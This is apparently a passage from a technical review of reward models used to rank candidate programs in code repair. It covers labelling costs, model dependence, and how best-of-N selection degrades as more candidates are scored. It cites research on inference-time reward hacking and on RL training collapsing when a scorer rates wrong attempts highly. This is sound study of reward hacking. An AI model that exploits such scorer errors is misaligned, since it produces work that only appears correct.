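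As with contest problems, much of the gap remains. *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) used four openly available scorers to choose among 32 attempts by a 7-billion-parameter agent. At least one attempt was correct for 76.0% of the issues, but the scorers picked a correct one for only 52.9% to 57.9%.

### What the labels cost and depend on

ReLoc, CodePRM and MARS²-T+ all need private tests for their training problems, though not for the problems they later solve. Weak private tests lead to wrong labels. If a pseudo-correct program passes them, ReLoc assigns it a distance of 0 and its parent a distance of 1. The reward model then learns to favour the mistakes that the tests missed.

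Producing the labels takes far more computation than using the finished ranker. Sharony and colleagues generated and tested 12.2 million programs for their complete collection. When trained on only 1% of the main training data, their ranker needed 14.67 revisions per fix, compared with 11.90 when trained on all of it. The trained ranker can score three edits in about 8 milliseconds on one H100 GPU. They estimate that scoring all the edits in a search takes about as much computation as half a revision, while the ranker saves about three revisions compared with AB-MCTS.

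Labels based on revision distance also depend on the model that writes the revisions. Sharony and colleagues had four models repair the same set of about 45,000 starting programs. Qwen3-Coder-30B could fix 27.4% of them in one revision, while Nemotron-Cascade2 could fix 57.6%. The difficulty rankings of the programs were only partly similar across models, with rank correlations between 0.52 and 0.68.

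Qwen3-Coder-30B needed 13.99 revisions per fix when guided by a ranker trained on Nemotron-Cascade2's revisions, compared with 11.85 when the ranker was trained on its own. The difference was smaller for Nemotron-Cascade2, which needed 5.51 revisions per fix with a ranker trained on Qwen3-Coder-30B's revisions and 5.25 with one trained on its own. Qwen3-Coder-30B was the weakest of the four models at repair but provided the best training data for guiding the others, probably because its trees contain more fixes that take several steps. Training on data from all four models gave slightly better results still.

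### When more candidates make a ranker worse

When a system chooses programs using only public tests, sampling more programs eventually stops helping but doesn't make the final choice worse, because the system picks at random among those that pass. A reward model seldom gives two programs the same score, and the system submits the highest-scoring one. The more programs the model scores, the more likely it is to give a wrong one an extremely high score.

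Suppose 20% of a model's programs are correct, and a ranker scores every correct program above every wrong one, except for 1% of the wrong programs, which get the highest scores of all. These make up 0.8% of all programs. The system submits a correct program if it draws at least one correct program and none of these exceptions, which for N programs has a probability of

0.992^N − 0.792^N

In the last column of the table, programs must also pass three public tests. As in the earlier example, 25.7% of wrong programs pass them, and the exceptions are assumed to pass at the same rate.

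| Programs | Ranker alone | Public tests, then ranker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 65% | 67% |
| 10 | 83% | 87% |
| 20 | 84% | 95% |
| 100 | 45% | 81% |

The ranker alone does very well with 20 programs but much worse with 100. The gate delays the decline because it removes most of the exceptions, but some still pass.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) found the same rise and fall in experiments, where best-of-N sampling with a reward model first improved accuracy and then lowered it as N grew. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that this pattern is inevitable for a broad class of selection methods that rely on an imperfect reward model. For patches, Shum and colleagues found that scorers trained on fewer than 5,000 examples could get worse as the number of attempts grew, while those trained on more than 20,000 generally kept improving.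 They note that a single wrong attempt with a very high score can be selected over correct ones.

One remedy is to trust high scores less. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes a pessimistic way of scoring, based on the idea that a reward model makes its worst errors on answers unlike those in its training data. It notes that earlier pessimistic methods were often too cautious and rejected better answers that were only slightly unusual. Its experiments include school mathematics problems, so its value for choosing programs remains to be shown.

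The same risk exists when a ranker provides the reward in reinforcement learning, because training moves the model towards whatever scores well. Shum and colleagues compared two scorers that were almost equally good at choosing among finished attempts, with gains of 4.7 and 4.5 points. When used as training rewards, one led to steady improvement and the other made training collapse. The one that caused the collapse had a lower AUC and gave many wrong attempts high scores. Such errors matter little when choosing a single attempt, as long as the top choice is still right, but they mislead a model that learns from every attempt. A model trained with a scorer chosen for accuracy across all attempts solved 3 points more of SWE-bench Verified than one trained with test results alone.
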